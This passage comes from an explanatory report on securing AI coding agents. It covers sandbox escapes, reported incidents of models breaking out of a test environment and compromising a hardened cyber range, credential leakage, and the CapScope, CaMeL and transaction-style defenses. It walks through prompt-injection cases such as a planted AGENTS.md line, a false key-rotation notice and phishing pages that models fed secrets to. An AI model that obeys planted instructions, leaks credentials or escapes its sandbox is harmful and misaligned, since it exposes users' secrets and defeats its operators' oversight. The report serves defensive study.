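The first half of the reply is incomplete. An agent's own configuration files can be listed, but a project's build scripts and test settings can also contain commands, and blocking edits to them would prevent ordinary work because the agent often has to change them. Confining every program that reads the project is more thorough, but the developer then has to open, build and test the project inside the sandbox too, where her usual tools and logins may be missing. The finished software eventually has to run outside the sandbox, and somebody has to judge the change before then. NVIDIA's guidance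 explicitly excludes the risks of wrong or manipulated agent output and treats them as the user's responsibility.

### Escapes by more capable models

A model may also break out of the sandbox. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic contrasts this with its own incidents, where the route to the internet was already open. AISI, which released a benchmark for container escapes in March, recommends sandboxing and monitoring for models like Astra but warns that both could become less reliable as models improve.

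A result from December 2026 adds to that concern, although it involves a network of computers rather than a sandbox on one machine. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI had hardened, with no planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra gained the target administrator access in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

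The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were responding, and one of Windows' main credential protections was off. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models' only goal was to break in, and they had many hours to do it, whereas a coding agent whose connection is refused usually has an easier way to finish its job. The result still weakens any argument that a boundary is safe because an expert would need days to get through it.

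For most developers, a badly configured sandbox is probably a more immediate risk than a sophisticated escape. Anthropic's test environment had an open internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about, and AISI's range had the faulty router, although both organisations specialise in this kind of testing. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs while they ran, could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. A developer can do a basic version of the first check in a few minutes by running a harmless program in the sandbox that tries to contact a forbidden address and write to a protected file. If either attempt succeeds, the sandbox isn't enforcing the intended rules.

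## The case for keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

A program that escapes its sandbox, or a command that a classifier wrongly approves, can steal only the secrets it can reach. Some designers therefore arrange the system so that the agent never holds any. An agent can't print, summarise or hand over a key it has never had, even if a planted instruction, a malicious library or its own mistake leads it to try. If the shop's shell had held no deployment token that morning, the seventh call would have sent the stranger only ordinary settings.

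### How a shell exposes secrets

Developers often put keys in environment variables to keep them out of the source code. But each program passes its variables on to the programs it starts, so the shop's token goes from the shell to the harness, then to the test runner and every library the test loads.

Other secrets are in files. Command-line tools for cloud services often save login details in the user's home folder, SSH keeps its private keys there, and many projects store secrets in a .env settings file. The agent can read all of these because it runs under the owner's account. Even a read-only code folder can contain keys, so Anthropic suggests copying only the source files the job needs.

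A secret in command output enters the context and usually the harness's session log. Writing for the security company Pillar, Sarig (2026) warns in *Your Agent Harness Has More Privilege Than Your Agent* that these logs record every secret that passed through the context and that harnesses rarely encrypt the logs.

In November 2025, the Shai-Hulud 2 malware spread through npm packages and searched each machine for secrets during installation. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that it found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, and that at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked when the company checked them. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The share of machines with more than ten secrets is about 30% in the report's text, but 44% when calculated from the counts in a chart on GitGuardian's website. Neither figure describes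 a typical laptop, because all these machines had installed a compromised package and 59% were automated build machines.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can leak a secret while doing its job sensibly. If a program can't connect to its database, the agent might print the program's settings to find out why, and the password in them would enter the agent's context. If a person did the same at a terminal, the password would usually go no further than the screen.

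*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) found this mismatch in many published skills, which often bundle scripts with their instructions. One skill for Google Workspace printed its access tokens, presumably because its developer found that useful while writing it.

Researchers took a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace and searched their text and code for signs of careless or hostile credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a container with Claude Code and fake credentials, three times normally and three times with an injection in the material the skill read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the original sample. They judged 83 of these malicious and 437 careless. Debug messages and other program output accounted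 for 73.5% of the issues in the careless skills.

The paper describes 466 of the 520 skills as leaking during normal execution, but its own classification doesn't support that number. In 237 of the careless skills, the leak appeared in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and they qualified because of the runs with an injection. Only 200 careless skills, about 1.2% of the sample, leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs, which is the better estimate of how many skills leak with no attacker involved. The study also didn't weight published skills by use, so a skill nobody installs counts as much as a popular one.

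Agents can also put a key into a commit. GitGuardian scans public commits on GitHub using pattern rules and a machine-learning model that discards false alarms. It found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. But public commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

GitGuardian reports a yearly leak rate of 3.2% for commits that name Claude Code as co-author, against 1.5% for all public commits. Its monthly figures for these commits peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by people alone. The yearly and monthly figures must use different counts, because months that never exceeded 3.1% can't average 3.2%. The monthly decline is probably the more useful result. Neither set of figures shows who was responsible for a leak, since a person may have pasted in the key or overridden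 a warning.

Connecting an agent to outside tools creates another place for keys to leak. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. That share is a minimum, because GitGuardian cannot automatically test many kinds of secret. Many official setup guides tell users to paste a key into the configuration file, and some users then commit the file.

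GitGuardian sells software for finding and managing secrets, so it benefits from reporting large totals. Its most useful finding for a developer is that more than 64% of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Deleting a key from a project doesn't disable it, and Chen and colleagues found that keys removed from 107 repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies. Only revoking the key at the service that issued it ends the exposure.

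### A safe command and a public reply

Many projects run an agent automatically on each proposed change. The agent reads the proposal, runs a few commands and posts its findings publicly. In July 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee disclosed flaws in such agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He had tested the agents with their default settings on the companies' own repositories.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how two reasonable decisions together leaked secrets. The harness approved a command because it looked safe, and a later stage published the output by default. Anthropic patched its workflow several times, and each time Meged found another route. He doesn't call the patches careless, but he thinks they closed particular holes and left later stages relying on an earlier stage's decision that something was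 safe.

The companies' advisories and fixes support the main findings, which matters because Novee sells security testing:

- **Google:** According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Gemini CLI automatically trusted settings in the project folder during unattended runs. With auto-approve on, it also ignored the user's list of permitted commands. Google fixed both in version 0.39.1, and the flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.
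- **Anthropic:** Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* covers a flaw in Claude Code versions up to 2.1.162. Anthropic had approved the whole of Hugging Face in advance for web requests, although attackers can keep files there too, and requests for those files could carry data out. GitLab's copy of the advisory states that users with automatic updates have already received the fix.
- **OpenAI:** Two stages of a Codex workflow shared a folder, so the second, more privileged stage could load instructions written during the first. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs and that all three companies have patched the flaws.

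Red Hat's preliminary severity score for the Hugging Face flaw is 5.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 9.1. The two assessments differ on how hard the attack is, whether a user has to do something first, and whether an attacker could change data as well as read it.

Meged wants each stage to recheck whether something is safe for that stage's purpose. A command that only reads data needs another check if its output will be public. Supporters of separate credentials would also ask why the job had access to the secrets. SecurityBrief US quotes Anthropic's own analysis that the exposure could affect "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets". A job that reviews code needs to read the proposal and post a comment. If its environment had held only the secrets needed for that, the same two decisions would have disclosed much less.

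Removing secrets from the agent's commands isn't always enough. Gemini CLI cleaned the environment of the programs it started, but Witts reports that those programs could still access secrets held by the process that started them. Secrets have to be kept where the agent's programs can't read them, usually outside the sandbox.

### Why redaction misses secrets

An easier approach is to leave the secrets where they are and search all output for them, redacting each match before it reaches the model, a log or a public thread. This catches simple accidental leaks, such as a library that crashes and prints the deployment token in its error message.

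Redaction tools generally use the same two methods as GitGuardian's scanner. The first looks for the fixed prefix or format of a provider's keys, so it misses keys from providers that nobody has written a rule for. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025 and cites them as an example of how protection lags behind new services. The second looks for strings that seem too random to be words, especially near a term like "password". Commit identifiers and file checksums look just as random, so a strict filter can remove text that a coding agent needs.

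Both methods search for characters, but the same secret can be written in different ones. Base64, a common way of writing data as plain text, turns a key into a string without the telltale opening. Programs often use it for legitimate reasons. Chen and colleagues found a skill whose developer had stored a secret in Base64 in the source code, where anyone who installed the skill could decode it. A harness that has a secret's exact value can also search for common encodings of it, but not for every possible transformation.

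A language model makes this harder because it can restate what it reads. If a password is made up of ordinary words, the model might translate them or describe them in a summary. A reader could then work out the password from a sentence that matches no pattern. (A later section covers systems that track data derived from a secret.)

Redaction also covers only text that passes through the harness. A malicious library that finds the token in its environment can send it straight to a server without printing anything.

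### One request through a credential broker

A credential broker holds secrets in a separate service and adds them to approved requests. The idea predates AI agents. For decades, developers have used a program called ssh-agent, which keeps a private key and uses it to prove the user's identity without giving the key to the connecting program.

Suppose the shop's developer puts a broker between her agent and the code host. Call 6, the push, could then work like this:

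1. The agent calls a git tool and names the repository, the branch and the commit. The call contains no key, and neither does the sandbox.
2. The tool sends the request to the broker, which runs outside the sandbox. Egress control leaves no other route to the code host.
3. The broker identifies the session and checks the destination. The request has to concern the shop's repository, since an attacker may have a repository on the same site.
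4. The broker checks the action. It allows a push to the branch for this fix but refuses a push to the main branch or a change to the repository's settings.
5. The broker connects to the code host, adds the credential and sends the request.
6. The broker logs the request and returns the code host's reply, after removing the credential if the reply repeats it.

Only the last two steps use the secret, and they run in a process that the agent's programs can't read. If the planted paragraph leads the agent to print its whole environment, the SSH key won't be in the output.

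Steps 3 and 4 require the broker to read the request, which is difficult because programs normally encrypt their web traffic all the way to the service. A simple proxy can see which site a program is connecting to, but it can't read the rest of the request or add a key. Anthropic describes two solutions. With a custom tool, like the git tool above, the broker makes the encrypted connection itself. Alternatively, a proxy can decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again. This works with any web service, but the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly.

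Ubl and Arora describe a proxy from their company, Vercel, that replaces any credential the code has put where the proxy inserts the real one. This makes it harder for a program to use an attacker's key to upload data to the attacker's account on a permitted site. They also recommend running the harness and the generated code in separate environments, because code that shares a sandbox with the harness can steal the harness's own credentials, such as its key for the model provider. Vercel sells both the proxy and the sandbox, but the reasoning applies to other products too.

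A broker also decides where a secret may go, a decision that models often get wrong. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models fake account details, along with emails that linked to either genuine or phishing pages. Every model sent secrets to some of the phishing pages, even when the user had only asked it to sort an inbox. In 768 further cases, a phishing email concerned a task that really needed doing, and the genuine address was available elsewhere. The models' rates of logging in at the genuine site without leaking anything ranged from 0% to 27.7% in these cases.

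When the user asked for a login, giving the models a list of trusted addresses and telling them to check it reduced both leaks and wrongly refused tasks for most models. But ordinary software can apply the benchmark's own rule for an authorised destination, which is that the page must be at the service's official address and have a valid secure connection. A broker that held the only copy of the account details and applied this rule would refuse every phishing page in the test, however convincing the email was. The models were filling in web forms rather than using a shell, but the same check works for both.

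### Shorter lives, narrower scopes and separate accounts

Some programs can't use a broker and need a real token. Its owner can still limit the damage from a leak.

| Measure | If someone steals the token | If someone redirects the agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short life | It stops working when it expires | No protection until then | Something has to issue new tokens reliably |
| Narrow scope | It opens only certain resources, for certain actions | The agent has the same limits | The service has to offer suitable scopes |
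| Separate account for the agent | The owner can revoke it without locking out the developer | The agent has only the rights granted to that account | Someone has to manage another account |

Making credentials expire quickly helps most with forgotten copies. An hour-long token in a session log is useless by the next day, whereas a permanent one may still work years later. Quick expiry helps much less against an automated attack, which may need only seconds. If the shop's token lasted an hour and someone stole it at a random moment, the thief would have half an hour on average to release a malicious version.

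GitGuardian recommends issuing short-lived access through a system such as SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running program an identity it can prove to other services. The program then needs no stored password. But the identity covers everything that runs as part of the program. If the invoice test shares the harness's identity, a malicious library in the test can request access too, so the test needs its own identity with fewer rights.

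Narrowly scoping a credential limits what a misdirected agent can do with it, and the same limits apply to anyone who steals it. Developers don't seem to use narrow scopes much. Among the working secrets from Shai-Hulud 2, GitGuardian counted 581 ordinary personal access tokens for GitHub and only 104 of the fine-grained kind, which an owner can limit to particular repositories and actions. Sometimes the service doesn't offer a narrow enough token. In the Cline case, any registry token that could publish nightly test versions could also publish full releases.

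Tools can have a narrow scope as well. Ubl and Arora describe a support agent working for one customer. If its tool accepts any customer number, an attacker can use injected text to make the agent enter a different one. The harness can prevent this by fixing the tool to the current customer, so that the agent doesn't supply a customer number at all.

If the agent has its own account, people can tell afterwards who did what. In the shop example, the agent pushes under the developer's name, so the project's history lists her as the author of a line that a stranger planted. With a separate account, her colleagues could see which commits came from the agent and need a closer look. The account would also start with no rights, so she would have to grant each one deliberately.

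### What a broker can't prevent

A broker keeps a credential secret but doesn't prevent its misuse. Ubl and Arora say of their own proxy that code in the sandbox can still make unexpected requests with the injected credential while it is running. Suppose the shop's broker lets the agent query the customer database. A planted instruction could lead the agent to read every customer's address and include the list in a pull request. The agent would never have the database password, and the broker would have approved each step.

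Stricter rules reduce this risk, but someone has to write and update them. The code host, for example, has separate functions for reading an issue, pushing a branch, adding a user and making a repository public. A broker that checks only the site's address permits all of them. A broker can check each function instead, but then its rules need updating whenever a task requires a function they don't yet allow, and a developer in a hurry may be tempted to allow everything.

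Putting many secrets in one place also makes that place more attractive to attackers. GitGuardian found that a flaw in Smithery, a company that lists and hosts MCP servers, exposed a token with far too many rights. An attacker could have used the token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. Sarig points out that when a harness logs in to websites for an agent, the agent never sees the password, but anyone who compromises the harness gets it. A broker should therefore be small, run nothing that the agent wrote, and hold only the secrets its users need.

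The shop's broker would let the planted line in AGENTS.md through. The agent would request a push to the correct repository and branch, and the broker would add the key. Fixing a rounding error gives the agent no reason to edit AGENTS.md, but the broker's list of destinations and actions doesn't include that information, so the broker would have no basis for refusing the push.

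## The case for fixing permissions before untrusted text is read

The shop's broker has no rule against the planted AGENTS.md line, but the harness could derive one from the developer's request. She asked the agent to fix a rounding error and push the result, which requires reading the project, editing some source code, running the tests and pushing one branch. Supporters of this view want the harness to list the permitted actions from the request alone, before the agent opens a file or a web page, and to refuse everything else. Nobody then has to judge whether a text is malicious. A planted paragraph may still lead the model to propose something harmful, but it can't add to the permitted actions because the harness fixed them before the model read it.

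The case rests on two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Least privilege means that every program and user works with the fewest privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Both are needed, because a program can do more than its job requires if its permissions are too broad or if some of its actions go unchecked. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because their job changes with each request, so someone has to work out the right privileges each time.

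### How CapScope stores and checks permissions

Bouras and colleagues, at Peking University, built CapScope to do this for coding agents. It extends Pi, an open-source agent, and turns each permission into a capability. The model names a file or command in plain text, and the harness looks for a matching permission in a store that the model can't read or change. The model never holds a capability itself, whereas Hardy wanted programs to hold capabilities and point to them.

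A capability is a pair *c* = (*e*, φ), where *e* is a type of effect (reading a file, writing a file or running a command) and φ is a test that accepts or rejects the arguments. The capability covers a tool call (*t*, **a**) if tool *t* has effect *e* and φ(**a**) is true. For example, a write capability for the folder src/ covers edits to source files there but not to AGENTS.md. The harness works out a path's real location before testing it, so a link inside src/ can't give access to a file outside it. Like Claude Code, the harness checks each part of a chained command separately.

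Three rules govern the capabilities:

1. **Mint** creates them. Before the agent reads any file contents, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction, turns it into a ceiling for the whole task and freezes it.
2. **Derive** narrows them. When an agent delegates work, it requests a set of capabilities *C*′ for the sub-agent. The harness grants only *C*″ = {*c*′ ∈ *C*′ : *c*′ ≼ *c* for some *c* in *D*}, where *D* is the delegation ceiling. The symbol ≼ means that both capabilities have the same effect type and that *c* accepts everything *c*′ accepts.
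3. **Invoke** checks them. A tool call runs only if a capability in the calling agent's own store covers it. Otherwise the model receives a refusal.

Every action that passes the check therefore traces back to permissions minted before any planted text could reach the agent. This guarantee depends on every action going through the check, the checking code being correct, and file names containing no instructions. File names matter because the minting model reads them, and Bouras and colleagues did not include attacks through file names in their test.

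Each agent has its own store. The main agent, called the orchestrator, can grant a sub-agent permission to write files without having that permission itself, as long as the ceiling includes it.

### The false key-rotation notice

In the signing-key scenario, a developer asks for a fix to failing tests in an authentication module. The ceiling allows the agents to read the project, write in src/, and run the tests and a type checker. The orchestrator gives the test run to one sub-agent, the runner, which may read the tests folder and run the tests. A second sub-agent, the patcher, will edit the source code later.

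The false notice then appears in the test output, and the runner proposes writing the attacker's key to a file in src/. The harness refuses because the runner's store has no write capability.

A list of forbidden files would have allowed the edit, because the target is an ordinary source file. A single permission list for the whole task would also have allowed it, since the repair requires writing in src/. CapScope can block the edit because one agent reads the test output and a different one edits the code.

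However, the runner can still report the notice to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator treats it as genuine and asks the patcher to install the key, the patcher may have permission to do so. Separate stores interrupt the attack, but what one agent reads can still influence another agent's instructions.

### The experiment

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. In each run, they planted an injection in one of five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. Each injection was an instruction to do something plausible that the repair didn't need, such as running a project utility, and the action left a marker on the disk if carried out. An orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier made the repairs under each of four kinds of permission. The team tried every combination three times, for a total of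 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 300 runs, all on the model Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden files and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One list per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference, because the injected actions were ordinary project work that it didn't forbid. The shared list is the most direct test of this section's view, since the harness wrote it for the task before any agent read the planted text. It lowered successful attacks only from 47 to 33. When CapScope also gave each agent its own permissions, the number fell to 3. A single-agent harness, like the one in the shop example, would probably get protection closer to the shared list's.

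All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md, in 15 runs, compared with 11 successes in 15 runs under the shared list. Bouras and colleagues name two causes but don't say how many of the three attacks each explains. Sometimes a grant was wider than the subtask required, such as permission to write anywhere in a folder when the job involved one file. In other cases, the planted text influenced how the orchestrator described a subtask, and the sub-agent then received the capability the attacker wanted. Either way, the action was within the ceiling, so the final check allowed it. AGENTS.md normally reaches the orchestrator, which requests the grants, but the README and skill files do too, and no attack through those succeeded. With 15 runs for each place, the difference could partly be chance.

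Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs failed because the mint left out the permission to edit the source code. In two more, the runner proposed the right edit, but the edit never reached the patcher. The other three passed their tests but hit the time limit. Blocked attacks also used up time. The model proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs and tried more than once in 27 of them, which helps explain why the mean time more than doubled.

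The results cover one model and five projects with one bug each. The attack texts stayed the same under all four kinds of permission, so none was tailored to CapScope. An attacker who knew the design would have good reason to target the permissions the orchestrator grants.

### Tracking where data came from

CapScope checks which file an agent writes, but not where the contents came from. Information-flow tracking addresses this by labeling each piece of data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from untrusted data is untrusted too. A rule can then require that the decision to send money or change a password depend only on trusted data.

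These labels are hard to use with a language model because any part of its context may have influenced its answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper on Microsoft's FIDES, therefore conservatively applies the context's labels to the model's response. If the agent reads one web page directly, every later proposal counts as untrusted, even if it is harmless. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls this problem over-tainting. One solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

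That is the approach of CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing an agent between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

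1. A planning model receives the request but not the chat. It writes a short program that reads the chat, extracts an address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model reads the chat and returns an address. It has no tools, and the planning model never sees what it read.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. Before sending the message, it runs a policy function that allows or denies the call on the basis of the tags.

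The planning model has already written the program, so a planted chat message can't add a step to it. The message could still make the second model return the attacker's address, which the policy in the fourth step is meant to catch. But a rule against sending messages to untrusted addresses would also block a run with no attack, since Bob's real address comes from the same chat.

Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after seeing little progress for more than two years. CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining the choice and order of tool calls to a plan that depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan runs. If the program sends one message when an order is late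 and another when it isn't, a forged delivery date can change which message goes out, but it can't add a third message.

### The cost of planning before reading

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step industrial tasks that an orchestrator divides among four specialised agents. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers turned off all data policies, so these losses come from planning in advance.

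Most failures occurred because the plan was fixed before the agent had read any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a tool returns something unexpected, but CaMeL can only follow branches that the planner included in advance. In some runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, which the rest of the program used as if it were the requested data. The planner also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add those formats to the tool descriptions.

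Data policies reduce task completion further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halves CaMeL's task completion in the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents under injection. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. A competitor adapted CaMeL for that comparison, which may partly explain the low score.

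The second model also takes time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that it roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a job such as reviewing ten emails can take more than ten seconds. Planning once still uses fewer tokens than calling the planner repeatedly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies these designs to agents that operate a screen, and reports a token overhead of 1.88× for a version of CaMeL and 29.6× for a version of FIDES that called the planner again at every step.

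These tests don't cover programming, a task that suits CaMeL poorly. In the shop example, the right edit depends on the error message and the existing code, both untrusted. The planner could write "run the test, fix the function responsible, run the test again", but the second model would have to write the fix. CaMeL would then guarantee the order of the steps, but planted text could still shape the code.

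### Repairs and extensions to CaMeL

Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. Its interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program assigns the variable a value. If a program skips an assignment because an account balance is high, the unchanged variable reveals something about the balance but keeps its public label. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that the labels don't cover. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, so repeated attempts can leak the secret a little at a time.

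CaMeL has no proof that rules out such gaps. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs about how its interpreter handles labels. In the banking test, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and the attack succeeded in 2 of the 1,296 attacked runs. In both runs, the agent's plan had declared untrusted data to be trusted, which the language permits.

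CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the plan could take and checks each one against rules, such as a rule that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as an example and tries again. This avoids finding the problem after most of the work is done. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT can reject a safe plan.

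Delegation weakens CaMeL's guarantee much as it weakens CapScope's. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database didn't affect the plans of the first two agents. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent also emailed the data to an outsider.

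Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data to a sub-agent separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without any of this protection, so the test's attacks may be too weak to show what a determined attacker could do. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average. CapScope allows tainted instructions between agents and relies on the ceiling to limit the harm.

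### Bad guesses and changing needs

Fixing the list in advance makes both security and usefulness depend on the first guess. A guess that is too broad can allow the attacks that got past CapScope, while one that is too narrow stops legitimate work. For example, the shop's rounding error might come from a tax module that the developer's request didn't mention. CapScope can ask the user to approve one more capability, which counts as a new mint, but planted text may have led the agent to request it. People tend to approve such prompts without reading them, though the user should see fewer of them.

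The guess is also only as trustworthy as the request. Cline's workflow pasted a stranger's issue title into the prompt. If a harness treated that whole prompt as the user's request, an attacker's text would help determine the permissions.

For some tasks, nobody can write a useful list of permitted actions at the start. A developer who asks an agent to set up an unfamiliar project wants it to follow the README, but nobody knows which commands that involves until the agent reads it. In other cases, the action is predictable, but whether it is safe depends on what a tool returns. Delattre and colleagues prove that if an action is safe after one tool result and unsafe after another, a rule that doesn't use the result must be wrong once, because it gives the same answer both times. In their tests, this applied to about 44% of matched pairs of cases, though they didn't measure how common it is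 in real deployments.

Their system, CAGE, makes the decision after the tool returns. It reads only checked fields, such as a number or a category, so planted sentences can't reach it. It also allows for small errors in the record. Suppose a payment has a risk score of 0.46, labelled as coming from a credit check, where the limit is 0.60. The label might be out of date, and the score might really come from a sanctions check, where the limit is 0.52. The score might also be up to 0.10 too low. Either error alone leaves the payment within the limit, but together they could give 0.56 against a limit of 0.52, so CAGE sends the payment to a person. The method suits structured records such as payments better than test output and documentation, which are mostly free text.

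### Harm within the permitted actions

A correct list of permissions can still permit harm, because an allowed test command runs the project's own code. Bouras and colleagues therefore accept that CapScope still needs a process sandbox. CapScope also doesn't keep files confidential, because it lets agents use search commands that can look outside the folders they have permission to read.

Two permitted actions can also combine to leak data. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to copy a settings file from another project and later to publish the new project on GitHub. If the file contains a private key, the agent publishes the key along with the project. The researchers saw Claude Haiku 4.5 do this. A fixed list of permitted actions for the task either allows the leak or blocks the push even when the file is harmless.

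A design from Brown University sets a new policy just before each tool call. Code analysis works out what a tool can do, including effects that its description leaves out, such as sending usage statistics. Small sandboxes inside the tool then enforce the policy for that call. After the agent copies a secret, for example, the next call might run with the file hidden. The prototype made the right decision in both harmless and harmful versions of three scenarios. Each of the alternatives, including a single sandbox around all the tools, got some wrong. But the researchers assumed that a reliable policy already existed for every call, and writing that policy is the hard part.

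A policy that changes between calls can also refuse an action after earlier actions in the same task have taken effect. If the harness refuses the shop agent's second test run, the agent will already have edited the rounding module.

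## The case for treating a task as a transaction

Most harnesses let each action take effect as soon as it runs, so refusing an action late in a task leaves the earlier changes in place. Supporters of transactions want the harness to hold back a task's changes until the agent has finished. The harness can then check the changes together and apply or discard them all.

Judging a task's steps together can reveal harm that doesn't show in any single step. In the earlier auditor case, a check can detect the harm only if it covers both copying the invoice rows and sending the report.

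*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) states this argument formally. Let *H* be everything that has happened in a task, and let π(*H*) be the part of it that a check observes. If a harmful history *H* and a harmless history *H*′ look the same to the check (π(*H*) = π(*H*′)), it can't reliably tell which one to stop. A check at the end of the task has the most evidence, but it comes too late if something irreversible has already happened.

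### Commit and rollback in databases

To move $500 between accounts, a bank's database subtracts the money from one account and adds it to the other. A crash between the two steps would lose the money, so the bank groups them into a transaction. If both steps succeed, the database commits them, making them permanent. Otherwise, it aborts the transaction and rolls it back, restoring the earlier balances. Isolation keeps other users from seeing the half-finished transfer, when the money is in neither account.

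A database transaction works because the database controls all the data involved. A harness can control the files on one machine, but not the inbox that receives an email or the airline that takes a booking. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the classic output commit problem, in which restoring a program to a saved state doesn't undo its effects on other systems.

The nearest substitute for rolling back an outside action is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as refunding a charge. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting long transactions into steps, each with its own compensating step, and called the result a saga. But compensation can leave traces, such as a cancellation fee or a customer who has already seen the charge.

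Agents also fit the database model poorly because their tasks can last for minutes or hours. If the harness locks everything the agent has read, other people can't work on it in the meantime. If it doesn't, the data may change before the agent finishes. Correctness is also harder to check. A database can check that a balance never falls below zero, but no rule that simple can establish that an agent did what its user meant.

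### Early designs for undoing untrusted work

Programmers put transactions around untrusted code before language models could use tools. *Transaction-based Sandboxing for JavaScript* (Keil and Thiemann, 2016) describes DecentJS, a sandbox for scripts that a website loads from other companies. When a script changes an object, the change goes into a shadow copy that exists only inside the sandbox. DecentJS logs every read and write, and the website can then commit or roll back the changes, individually or together. DecentJS can also detect when a value outside the sandbox has changed since the script finished, a problem that agents have too.

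In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it. Their system, GoEx, therefore runs the action first and lets the user undo it afterwards. They concede that this order doesn't suit every job, and that for an audit report, for example, it may be better to check the process.

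GoEx looks up an undo call for each action in a table. If the table has none, the language model proposes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. A wrong proposal can therefore do damage the first time it runs. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those actions. With a database, GoEx can instead hold a transaction open until the user commits it, so a user could discard a deletion like the one in the Replit case before it became permanent.

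When an action can't be undone, GoEx falls back on what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement, which means limiting in advance how much harm the action could do. For example, a user might let the agent read emails but not send them. The prototype chooses which credentials to provide by searching the user's request for the name of a service. This rule is crude, and the paper reports no tests of how reliably either method works.

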